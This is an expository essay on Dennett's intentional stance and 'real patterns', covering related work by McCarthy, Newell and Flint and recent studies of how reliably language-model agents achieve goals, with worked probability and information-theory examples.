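# The intentional stance and real patterns as grounds for predicting what agents achieve

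## Three ways to predict what a system will do

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what a person, an animal or a machine will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent ought to do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method and spent much of his career defending it. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. A driver who sees a woman at the kerb glance at the traffic and step back expects her to wait, and can be right without knowing anything about her nervous system.

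Dennett held that the intentional stance picks out something objective in the world and is not merely convenient. On his view, any system that it predicts reliably enough has beliefs in the full sense of the word. This claim now matters in practice, because people use the same method to predict the behaviour of AI systems whose inner workings nobody can follow in detail. They work out what the system seems to be trying to achieve and predict what it will do from that.

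### A chess computer and an alarm clock

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced the idea with a chess-playing computer and an opponent who wants to predict its next move. The opponent could take the physical stance, which means starting from the machine's physical state and using the laws of nature to trace how the energy of a keystroke spreads through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be pointless, because too many variables matter for any calculator to handle. People mostly use the physical stance when something has broken and a single obvious fact is enough to predict the result, as when flood water in the computer will stop it from playing.

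An opponent who has the program can do better. She can work out the machine's reply by following the instructions by hand, whatever its switches are made of. She is using the design stance, which predicts what a system will do from the functions of its parts, assuming that each part does its job. She can choose how finely to divide the machine, treating its smallest parts as routines that generate strategies and test consequences, as multipliers and dividers, or as single transistors.

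By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. The remaining method, the intentional stance, is to work out which move would be best, given the rules and aims of chess and the position on the board, and to expect that move. It still assumes that the machine works as designed, and it adds the assumption that the design is good.

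Each added assumption makes prediction easier but adds a way for it to fail. Predictions from the design stance fail when the system malfunctions. Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail because of any weakness in the design, which is why Dennett called them "very precarious". He gave other reasons they can fail in chess. The opponent may not know what information or goals the computer has, or these may not single out one best move. The opponent may also play worse than the computer and miss the move it will make. This last problem applies to every system that outperforms the people trying to predict it. They cannot name its moves by this method, though they may be able to say other things about the game.

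A person can switch between stances toward the same system. They can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, used an alarm clock to mark the border between the design stance and the physical stance. Almost anyone can tell when the clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. Someone who wants a finer prediction can look at the gears and still ignore what metal they are made of. But if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, knowledge of its design no longer helps, and the predictor has to return to physics. The design stance works only for behaviour that the design provides for. The intentional stance has a similar limit, because real agents forget things, get tired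 and break down, and past a certain point there is no sensible answer to what a rational agent in their position would do.

### The procedure, step by step

In 1981 Dennett described the intentional stance as a series of steps. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and on the same grounds what desires it ought to have. The predictor then reasons from those beliefs and desires to what the agent ought to do. In many cases, but not all, this yields a definite answer, which becomes the prediction.

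The 1971 article gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. The observer supposes that the mouse has noticed both and that it wants to eat and to avoid danger, and concludes that it will go towards the cheese. The observer can apply the recipe without knowing anything about maze experiments or this mouse's training.

The rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. A person sitting in a room will normally know who else is there, but not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers. She could easily have counted, but the ratio doesn't affect anything she cares about. The rule attributes somewhat too much, since people forget even important things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which Dennett thought required a special explanation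 consisting mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man who mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he seems to see a snake, that he is in a bar and that the stool is a yard away. Dennett guessed that the rule would cover more than nine-tenths of anyone's beliefs if there were an agreed way to count them, which he very much doubted.

The predictor first attributes a few basic desires that hardly anyone needs to justify: survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the system believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. A strange or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, as a false belief does. A diner can say that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, which is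 more exact than any desire an observer could attribute to him from his behaviour alone. Dennett warned that the diner's words may also be more exact than his desire was before he spoke.

A predictor can infer an agent's desires from its behaviour only with some prior view of its beliefs, and vice versa. Dennett acknowledged this circularity in 1971 and named three supports for attributing beliefs and desires: the creature's demonstrable needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. He imagined travellers on a distant planet who find unfamiliar things moving about, multiplying and decaying. If the travellers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work, they can identify what threatens and what sustains these creatures, and start attributing beliefs and desires at once. The method is therefore only as secure as the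 reason for expecting good design, and a predictor who has no such reason for some new kind of system has lost one of the three supports.

The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is ideally rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and has no contradictory beliefs. The predictor then weakens this assumption as the evidence requires. A mouse, for example, needs to draw only the conclusions that matter to its current situation. But the predictor has to assume some rationality, because if an agent could draw any conclusion or none from its beliefs, attributing beliefs to it would not rule out any behavior.

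When a prediction fails, people seldom begin by giving up the assumption that the agent is rational. They suppose that the person did not hear, does not know English, or cares more about something else than they had thought. Dennett did not treat this habit as a problem, and the revised explanation is often correct. But a predictor who adjusts the attributed beliefs and desires after each surprise can explain anything that has already happened, so the method has to be tested on what has not happened yet. Dennett used this test to rule out the claim that a lectern wants to stay where it is, because attributing that desire to the lectern does not help anyone predict more than they already could.

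### What makes something a believer

In 1971 Dennett took no position on whether the chess computer really has beliefs. He called it an intentional system, meaning a system whose behaviour one can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He added that a predictor who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will do the same calculation and get the same result. He also held that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how someone goes about predicting it, which seems to make belief depend on the observer.

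*True Believers* is bolder on the first point and retracts much of the second. It now defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and over a wide range, and holds that being a believer is nothing more than being such a system. To hold a particular belief is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Dennett placed this between two familiar views. A realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact inside the person about which an observer can only make educated guesses. An interpretationist thinks that it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett agreed with the realist that belief is an objective matter, and with the interpretationist that an observer can detect it only by adopting a certain strategy and seeing how well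 it predicts. Observers are free to choose whether to take the stance, but whether it would succeed if adopted is an objective fact, even for observers clever enough to manage without it, such as the Martian physicists Dennett imagined.

Dennett accepted, as a drawback of his position, that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person believes. This happens when the rules of interpretation yield no stable interpretation, as with people who deceive themselves. Two rival interpretations may also do about equally well. A strong realist will say that the person still has definite beliefs and the method has failed to find them.

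A forecaster doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. Someone can deny that a chess computer believes anything and still predict its moves by asking what would be good for its side. The forecaster does need the more modest claim that the success of the stance is a matter of fact, since otherwise there would be nothing to test. Dennett also separated his claim about patterns in behaviour from any claim about machinery. He thought it likely that the brain contains something like sentences that correspond to a person's beliefs, but he insisted that this hypothesis could turn out false while the predictions went on working. He reprinted the essay in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, titled after a term he had already used in 1971.

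### Two parallel proposals from AI research

Computer scientists arrived at much the same idea from the practical side. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked why anyone should attribute beliefs to a program when its complete listing is available and a simulation would show everything it does. He answered that the program's state at a given moment is usually hidden even from people who have the listing, and that a simulation of the program together with its environment may run a billion times too slowly. He also argued that attributing beliefs to a program can support general statements about it that no finite number of simulations would establish. His example was a time-sharing system, the software that divided one large computer among many users. When the system will not run a user's job, a technician can guess that it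 believes the job has just run, or that the user's quota is exhausted, and can often test these guesses with little understanding of the code.

McCarthy also wanted standards for telling a good attribution from a bad one, which Dennett had left rather loose. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Anyone can invent such a *B*, so McCarthy added a second condition, β(*W*, *M*, *B*), which holds when *B* is a good account of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. A good *B* gives the machine a fairly consistent set of beliefs that includes the obvious consequences of some of them and changes in a reasonable way as new information comes in. Under a good *B*, the machine mostly does what it believes will achieve its goals. If two accounts explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, which is why a stone is given none. The machine then counts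 as believing *p* if all the reasonably good accounts agree that it does. McCarthy admitted that these criteria were vague, but he expected that, for systems of practical interest, radically different accounts would not all meet them. He was less willing than Dennett to attribute beliefs to the chess programs of the day. He wrote that their beliefs almost always concerned particular positions, and that none of them could represent a general thought, such as that a backward pawn is a target for pressure. An attribution can therefore predict a machine's behaviour tolerably well and still credit it with beliefs it doesn't have.

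*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), the other proposal, began as the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence; the journal version is Newell (1982). Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs, and someone who works at one level can largely ignore the levels below. Allen Newell proposed one more level, above the program. At this level, an agent has only a body, goals and knowledge, and a single law governs what it does: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer can attribute to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this law. The observer doesn't need a working model of the processing inside. Newell presented the existence of this level as a scientific hypothesis that might be wrong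 and, like Dennett, denied that it was just a point of view.

Newell's law is weaker than the assumption in Dennett's chess example because it has no notion of a best action. If two actions both lead to the goal, the law selects both and leaves open which one the agent takes. If the agent has two goals, the law selects the actions that serve both, and there may be none. Newell called the resulting description radically incomplete and illustrated the point with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides her rival, and she signals to her lover which one to open. A full account of what she knows and wants does not determine which door she chooses.

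### Goals, policies and outcomes

A goal attribution is a hypothesis that a system pursues a stated goal, used to predict what the system will do. Two terms from decision theory and AI research make such hypotheses more exact. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a complete policy describes everything the system would do. A utility function ranks outcomes numerically to represent what a predictor thinks an agent wants.

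Newell considered closing the gaps in his law by giving the agent a utility function detailed enough to settle every choice, but he thought this gave up the enterprise. Such a function lists preferences that already fix the action in every state, so the action is no longer predicted from the agent's knowledge and goals. For example, the princess's choice would follow from her utility function only because someone had written the choice into it.

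The gaps matter less for outcome forecasts, which predict the result a system will bring about but not the steps it will take. If several actions would achieve the goal, a predictor may have no idea which one the agent will choose and still expect it to succeed, provided the agent has sound knowledge and sufficient ability. Both conditions are substantial, and attributing a goal to the agent does not show that it meets them.

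Dennett wrote that the intentional stance works with people "almost all the time" and with most other mammals most of the time. He supported this with examples, many of them persuasive, but did not report how often the predictions succeeded. This leaves open what such predictions are good for and when they fail.

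## Why a goal predicts the result better than the steps

An observer who knows what someone wants can often predict the outcome but can say very little about the steps leading to it. A guest who has promised to come to dinner will probably arrive, though her host can't say which streets she will take or whether she will stop for petrol. Dennett counted this lack of detail among the strengths of the intentional stance, because a prediction that leaves the details open can still be correct when they change.

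### Coarse predictions and chains of them

Chess players can rarely predict an opponent's next move, except when one move is clearly the least bad. But they can ignore most of the legal moves, because the opponent has no good reason to make them. Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) wrote that the intentional stance usually eliminates only ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave four out of forty. He gave no count to support either figure.

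Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, or the exact words of a politician's speech. But in Dennett's examples, an observer can be confident that the trader will stay out of utilities for the day, or that the politician will back the unions even though his party opposes them. These predictions are safer partly because they are less specific, but safety alone doesn't make a prediction useful. It is even safer to predict that the trader will do something today. A less specific prediction is useful when it rules out things that could easily have happened.

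Coarse predictions can also serve as premises for further ones. Dennett imagined the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. A forecaster would have no past cases to count, but anyone could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet, that the Cabinet would support relieving the Secretary of his duties during an investigation, and that a news conference would follow, then newspaper stories, editorials and letters from readers. Dennett admitted that none of this is daring, but argued that no practical extension of physics or biology could predict this sequence of events under any description.

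A chain of predictions normally becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of ten links holds 95% of the time given the one before, the whole chain holds only 60% of the time. The Secretary's chain is more reliable because few of its links depend on one person. If a reporter misses the news conference, others will write the story. A forecaster who tried to predict which reporter would write it would be wrong far more often.

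Forecasting an outcome takes more than a goal and a coarse description. The examples of the trader and the politician show only that we can predict what kind of thing each will do, not whether he will get what he wants. Every trader wants to make a profit, so we can't use that goal to predict which traders will make one.

### The Martian and the telephone call

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection that led Dennett to his best-known example. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that they understand people as easily as engineers understand thermostats. By following the particles on Wall Street, they predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to treat anyone as having beliefs. Belief would then seem to exist only for observers with human limitations.

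Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But they miss that countless other movements and sounds, even those of another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Someone would make a similar mistake if she studied one spark plug down to the last atom but did not see that quite different devices could screw into the same socket and do the same job.

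A Martian could repeat the calculation as often as he liked, with the fingers moving differently each time, and find that the market reacted the same way. But if he described the cases only in physical terms, he would have no short way of saying what they had in common and would have to calculate each new case from the beginning.

Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner, then tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate an enormous number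 of interactions, including the car's braking at a junction five miles from the house, without which it would have hit another vehicle. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction. It must seem like magic to the Martian that she knew the man who got out to buy the wine would get back into the car.

When Dennett presented this in Oxford, an audience member objected that the Martian could include the Earthling in his calculations and so would not be surprised by her prediction. Dennett agreed that the Martian would foresee every word of it, but replied that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the traffic, the shop and the car could produce a true sentence about them.

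The contest is invented, and Dennett called the Earthling's prediction "a bit risky". She also has an unusually good clue, since the caller has just announced his plans. Still, the example shows that she needs less information because the driver watches the road and deals with what he meets there. If he had fallen asleep at the wheel, her ignorance of the junction would have mattered a great deal.

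Dennett compared such patterns with fate. He began the essay with Somerset Maugham's version of an old story in which a servant flees from Baghdad to Samarra to escape Death, who already has an appointment with him there. Fatalists believe that some outcomes will come about whatever anyone does. Dennett thought them wrong but "almost right", because people's beliefs and desires produce patterns that hold despite a great many accidents. Unlike a fated outcome, the outcome in the Mrs Gardner example depends on what the driver does. He will arrive despite most things that could happen on the road, but not if he changes his mind.

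A forecaster can test which factors affect a result by varying them. Dennett suggests comparing the crowds that a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw in New York and in Tokyo. What passers-by understand from the sign will predict the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering will. If the result changes when people's beliefs or desires change, but not when the means do, then beliefs and desires are the better basis for prediction. Dennett makes the same point with a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a simulated world of black and white cells.

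### Many routes to one result

Dennett did not lay out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. From the agent's starting point, many different sequences of actions lead to its goal.
2. When something disturbs one sequence, the agent notices and tries again or switches to another.
3. The probability of the result is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in it, including those that contain a detour or a second attempt.
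4. The result can therefore be nearly certain even though every particular sequence is improbable.

The addition in the third line holds for anything, including a leaf in the wind, which is always at least as likely to land in the garden as to land there by one particular path. An agent's result is probable because the agent tends to correct for disturbances.

Suppose a driver has to pass ten junctions to reach a town, and three turns at each junction are equally good. An observer with no reason to favour any of them gives a particular route a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The observer can predict that the driver will arrive without choosing among the routes. That prediction is still informative, because if each junction also has three turns that lead away from the town for good, a driver who turned at random would stay on a good route with a probability of only (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in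 1,024. The observer can expect this driver to do better by assuming that she wants to reach the town and knows the roads.

How likely she is to arrive depends on how often things go wrong and what she can do about it. If each of the ten steps independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If she can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is then 0.9975¹⁰, or about 97.5%. Her skill on each attempt hasn't changed, and her exact path is harder to predict because she might need a retry at any step.

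The advantage shrinks as the task gets longer, and each further retry restores much of it:

| Steps | No retry | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 78% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 8% | 88% |

These figures hold only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Often it isn't, because whatever caused the failure is still there. If the retry fails half the time, the chance of completing ten steps is 78% instead of 97.5%. The driver must also notice her mistake and still be able to continue, as she usually can after a wrong turn but not after a fall from a cliff.

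*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a real case of error correction over a very long task.

In a 2025 experiment, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) solved the 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, whose shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. With that many moves, even two retries per step would leave more than a hundred failures. The system collected at least three answers from the model for every step and chose between them by vote, collecting more when the vote was undecided. Voting can correct mistakes without anyone noticing them, provided that right answers tend to outnumber any particular wrong one. After the first three rounds the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, and the run finished without an error. This supports the claim about correction, but it doesn't test the claim about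 many routes, because the puzzle has only one shortest solution and so the steps were as predictable as the result.

Evidence from less tidy tasks is more mixed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models as agents, which used tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Across runs, the models chose similar kinds of action but varied their order, roughly as the argument would lead us to expect. Most also coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random. But a model's success at a given task often changed from one run to the next.

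Rabanser and colleagues use a strict measure of consistency. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², so a model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. A model can therefore score low and still have fairly good odds of success. But low scores do show that we can't predict the result of a particular attempt just from knowing what an agent is trying to do and that it can sometimes do it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Having more ways to solve a task makes the result more consistent only if the agent can recover from mistakes in most of them.

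The argument is also weaker when someone opposes the agent. Both players in a chess game want to win, so attributing that goal to them doesn't help predict which one will. The forecaster needs to know who is stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later applied this point to superhuman machines.

### Convergence with and without a goal

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes this behaviour in general form, without mentioning beliefs or desires. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes everything involved, so when people build a house, it consists of the builders, the materials and the site. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back and still finish the house.

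Many predictable things fail this test. A satellite follows a very regular orbit, but a push moves it into a new orbit, and it does not return to the old one. If someone moves one of several rolling billiard balls, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A physicist might predict either system very well, but only by tracking each disturbance.

One of Flint's examples shows how an observer can overestimate a basin. A short program finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². The program can still reach the answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. Flint holds that every basin has an edge, and he describes this one as containing every number the computer can represent. But if the new guess is −1, the program settles on the negative square root, and if it is 100, the adjustments overshoot by more each time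 and never settle. Someone who had tried only small positive numbers would have seen the program succeed every time and had no warning of either failure.

A ball rolling into a bowl meets his definition. It ends up at the bottom from almost any starting point on the side, and a nudge along the way changes its path but not where it stops. An observer can predict its resting place far more easily than its exact path. Yet the ball has no goal, and gravity and friction completely explain the result. A result that is easier to predict than the path is therefore not evidence of a goal.

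Attributing a goal to a system has to help predict how it will respond to obstacles. Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If there is a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops behind it, while a sufficiently capable robot lifts it over. Someone who thought the ball wanted to reach the bottom would wrongly expect it to find a way round. That expectation is useful for the robot because it applies even to obstacles that nobody has listed. Flint treats the difference as one of degree, since the robot corrects for many more kinds of disturbance than gravity does.

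He also notes that the robot is easier to redirect than the ball. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, whereas no comparably small change would make the ball roll there by itself. So a goal that has correctly predicted the robot's behavior at every obstacle in the valley may stop predicting it after a change too small for an observer to see.

*Defining optimization* calls simple attractors like the ball in the bowl "boring optimization", since most people use the word for something more surprising. A reviewer of Flint's essay proposed a sharper distinction, that an agent also learns and so can steer towards a result in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The ball's success depends on the shape of one bowl, whereas the driver in Dennett's story could have reached home through a town he had never seen by reading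 the signs. The intentional stance helps a forecaster most in cases like the driver's, because the forecaster doesn't need to know the details of the surroundings that the agent finds out for itself.

### Why the stance works

Dennett thought there were two quite different answers to why the intentional stance works. The first is that something has designed the system to behave sensibly. Engineers made the thermostat so that people could understand and control it in this way, and evolution made human beings who mostly believe and want what they ought to. The second would explain how the machinery produces sensible behaviour. This is easy to explain for a thermostat, but Dennett wrote in 1981 that "we just do not know" how it happens in a person.

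Dennett thought the answer from design was true but uninformative, because it leaves out how the system does what it does. Among the proposals he considered for filling this gap was one from followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who would treat a desire for ice cream as shorthand for a long history of being rewarded by eating it. Dennett objected that even if this were right, it would reveal little about how the brain regulates the resulting behaviour. He expected the brain to have sentence-like states because of a problem of complexity. A modest increase in what a system must handle, such as ten percent more words to recognise, tends to make its design vastly more complicated, and the brain must avoid this somehow. Human language was the only scheme of representation he knew of that extends so easily.

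Dennett later explained how behaviour could be orderly without an equally orderly mechanism behind it. Selection preserves some regularities because they are good design. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although no bird contains a statement of those principles. A creature could likewise follow a sound rule of thought without having the rule stated inside it.

There is now a partial mathematical answer to the question about machinery. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, together with choices between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving any of them must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The proof works by offering the agent choices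 between two incompatible goals. Its choice reveals which it is better placed to achieve, and enough choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability of such a transition is *P*, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an agent does at least half as well as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 subgoals, an observer could estimate the probability of a transition to within ten percentage points when the true probability is 50%. The agent needn't be very reliable for the estimate to be accurate, as long as it can pursue long enough goals.

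The theorem applies to any architecture and requires no rationality beyond this level of success. It assumes that the environment is finite and has fixed rules, and that the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the model recovered from a randomizing agent is less accurate. Both results assume that the agent is competent, so a forecaster can't use them to find out whether a given system is. They also concern what information the system's policy contains, not how the system stores or uses it.

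For most predictions, the forecaster needs a more specific version of Dennett's answer from design. People are products of evolution, which is a reason to expect some good sense from them in general. But a forecaster predicting that Mrs Gardner's husband will get home is helped more by knowing that he has driven the route many times and usually copes with traffic. For a machine, the corresponding evidence is that its makers built or trained it to achieve this kind of result and that it has done so under similar disturbances. The forecaster can use such evidence without knowing how the brain or the program works.

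Knowing how a system works becomes valuable near the limits of the conditions from which it can still reach its goal. Its record of success covers only the disturbances that have already occurred, so to predict how it will handle a new kind, a forecaster has to judge whether it would detect the disturbance and could respond. For example, reading the code of Flint's square-root program is enough to work out that a guess of 100 will make it fail, but watching it succeed is not.

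## What makes a pattern real

A forecaster who attributes a goal to a system relies on a pattern in its behaviour. People sometimes imagine patterns, as when they see faces in clouds, so she needs a way to tell those from patterns that support predictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett proposed a test based on the length of descriptions and illustrated it with a rectangle of printed dots.

### Six frames of dots

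The paper shows six of these rectangles, which Dennett calls frames and labels A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along every row to make five black squares with white gaps between them. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also made random mistakes. A table in the paper (reprinted in Bedau and Humphreys, *Emergence*, 2008) gives the error rate as 1% for frame D, 10% for B, 25% for A and C, 33% for E and 50% for F. The bars are obvious in frame D and still visible in A, C and E. Frame F looks like speckle, because at a 50% error rate each dot is equally likely to be black or white, whatever the rule.

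Dennett resisted saying that bar code is hidden in frame F as well just because the same program made it. He thought that a pattern must be something an observer could in principle recognise, and he made this idea precise by considering how many bits it takes to send a frame. The sender can always report the colour of each dot in turn. This complete list, the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Dennett inverted this definition and proposed that data contain a real pattern if there is a description of them that is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

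For frame D, the sender can state the bar-code rule and list the exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. Identifying one dot among 900 takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, so listing frame D's nine or so wrong dots takes roughly 88 bits. Frame B has about ninety wrong dots, and listing them takes about 883 bits, hardly fewer than the 900 in the bit map. Listing the 225 or so wrong dots in frame A would take more than twice as many bits as the bit map, even though anyone can see the bars.

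There is a better way to send the exceptions. A list puts them in an order, and the order doesn't matter. The sender only has to identify which set of dots is wrong. If *k* of the 900 dots are wrong, the number of possible sets is the number of ways of choosing *k* things from 900, and identifying one set takes the base-2 logarithm of that number. This comes to about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where *p* is the share of wrong dots and

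H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Information theorists call H the binary entropy. It is 0 when mistakes never happen and reaches its maximum of 1 when they happen half the time.

| Frame | Share of wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits to identify the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 88 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 883 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,208 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 2,915 | 823 |
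| F | 50% | 4,416 | 900 |

The sender also has to state the rule. This makes frame F's description slightly longer than its bit map, so bar code is not a real pattern there. In frame E, bar code saves only 77 bits, so it counts as real only if the rule fits into 77 bits, which depends on the language the sender writes it in. The difficulty arises because the frame is small. With 90,000 dots and the same share of mistakes, the saving would be about 7,700 bits and the rule would be hardly any longer.

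Dennett argued that we can't shorten the message by giving each frame a short name, such as F, and sending only the name, because a system of names has to cover every frame that anyone might want to send. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of this size, so the names would have to be as long as the bit maps.

Frame F probably contains a real pattern under this definition, although Dennett did not draw that conclusion. The mistakes in the frame came from a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output looks random. Someone who knew the generator and its starting value could probably describe the frame exactly in far fewer than 900 bits. The pattern would not be bar code, and nobody could find it by looking at the dots. A short description is useful to a forecaster only if she can find it and use it.

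Whether people notice a pattern depends on how it is presented and on their experience. Rewriting frame B in hexadecimal, which packs the dots into groups of four, would make it look random to almost anyone, because groups of four don't line up with blocks of ten. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces stand on random squares. Novices find both boards equally hard. Dennett concluded that creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that people miss, and that these patterns are there all along.

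### Two people betting on the same dots

Often nobody needs an exact copy. Someone who only wants to know what kind of frame they are looking at can call it "bar code with 25% noise", which takes very few bits and fits A and C equally well, although their wrong dots are in different places. A copy editor goes further by treating the author's spelling mistakes as noise and removing them. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on how someone wants to use the data.

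Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones treats the series as a plain bar code pattern with as much noise as frame E, and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in the mistakes, so he uses a much more complicated rule and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that what Jones calls noise is really pattern and that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, but Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on it.

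Jones might even make more money than Brown. Suppose that someone who sees no pattern in the dots offers both men even odds, at £1 a bet. Over a hundred bets, Jones wins 67 and loses 33, for a profit of £34, while Brown makes £90. But if Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can place three bets for each of Brown's, Jones makes £102 in the time Brown takes to make £90.

Dennett thought that this choice between a simple pattern with many errors and a complicated one with few comes up everywhere. The right choice depends on how quickly someone needs an answer, how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation they can do. In many animals, the choice is a product of evolution. A bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, whereas an anteater treats a patch of ground as more or less full of ants. Engineers choose the simpler pattern when they use Newton's mechanics in place of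 Einstein's, and economists do so when they assume that everyone in a market is perfectly rational and informed. Attributing beliefs and desires also relies on a simple pattern with some errors, and Dennett held that two people could both bet successfully using different interpretations of the same person.

Jones and Brown bet on dots they have not seen, while the length of a description depends on the dots already on the page. Dennett moved from description to prediction without giving the argument a forecaster needs to justify that step.

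### Cells, gliders and a chess player

Dennett uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, to extend his argument from dots to people. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in ticks. The number of a cell's eight neighbours that are on determines whether the cell is on or off at the next tick. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise, it will be off.

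This rule is the whole physics of the Life world. Anyone who knows which cells are on can apply it to predict the next tick with certainty, and then each tick after that, so the physical stance never fails there.

In Life, a glider is a group of five cells that changes shape for four ticks and then reappears in its original shape, one cell further along the diagonal. The cells themselves can't move, and after a few cycles the glider consists of entirely different ones. But an observer who thinks in terms of gliders can say at once that a glider will be 25 cells further along the diagonal after 100 ticks, if nothing gets in its way. Stray cells can break a glider, and another group of cells, called an eater, can absorb a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predicting in terms of such groups is Life's version of the design stance, and it is faster but riskier than applying Conway's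 rule.

Someone could in principle use gliders, eaters and similar parts to build a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation that any computer can. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a version able to copy itself would take up about 10¹³ cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across, and from far enough away to see all of it, the machine would look like a hazy glow. Such a machine could play chess against itself. An observer who knew nothing about it would probably learn very little by watching it. But if she guessed that it was a chess computer and worked out which groups of cells stood for which moves, she could look for White's best move and predict the stream of gliders that would encode it. Her prediction would fail if the program played badly or if stray debris broke the machine.

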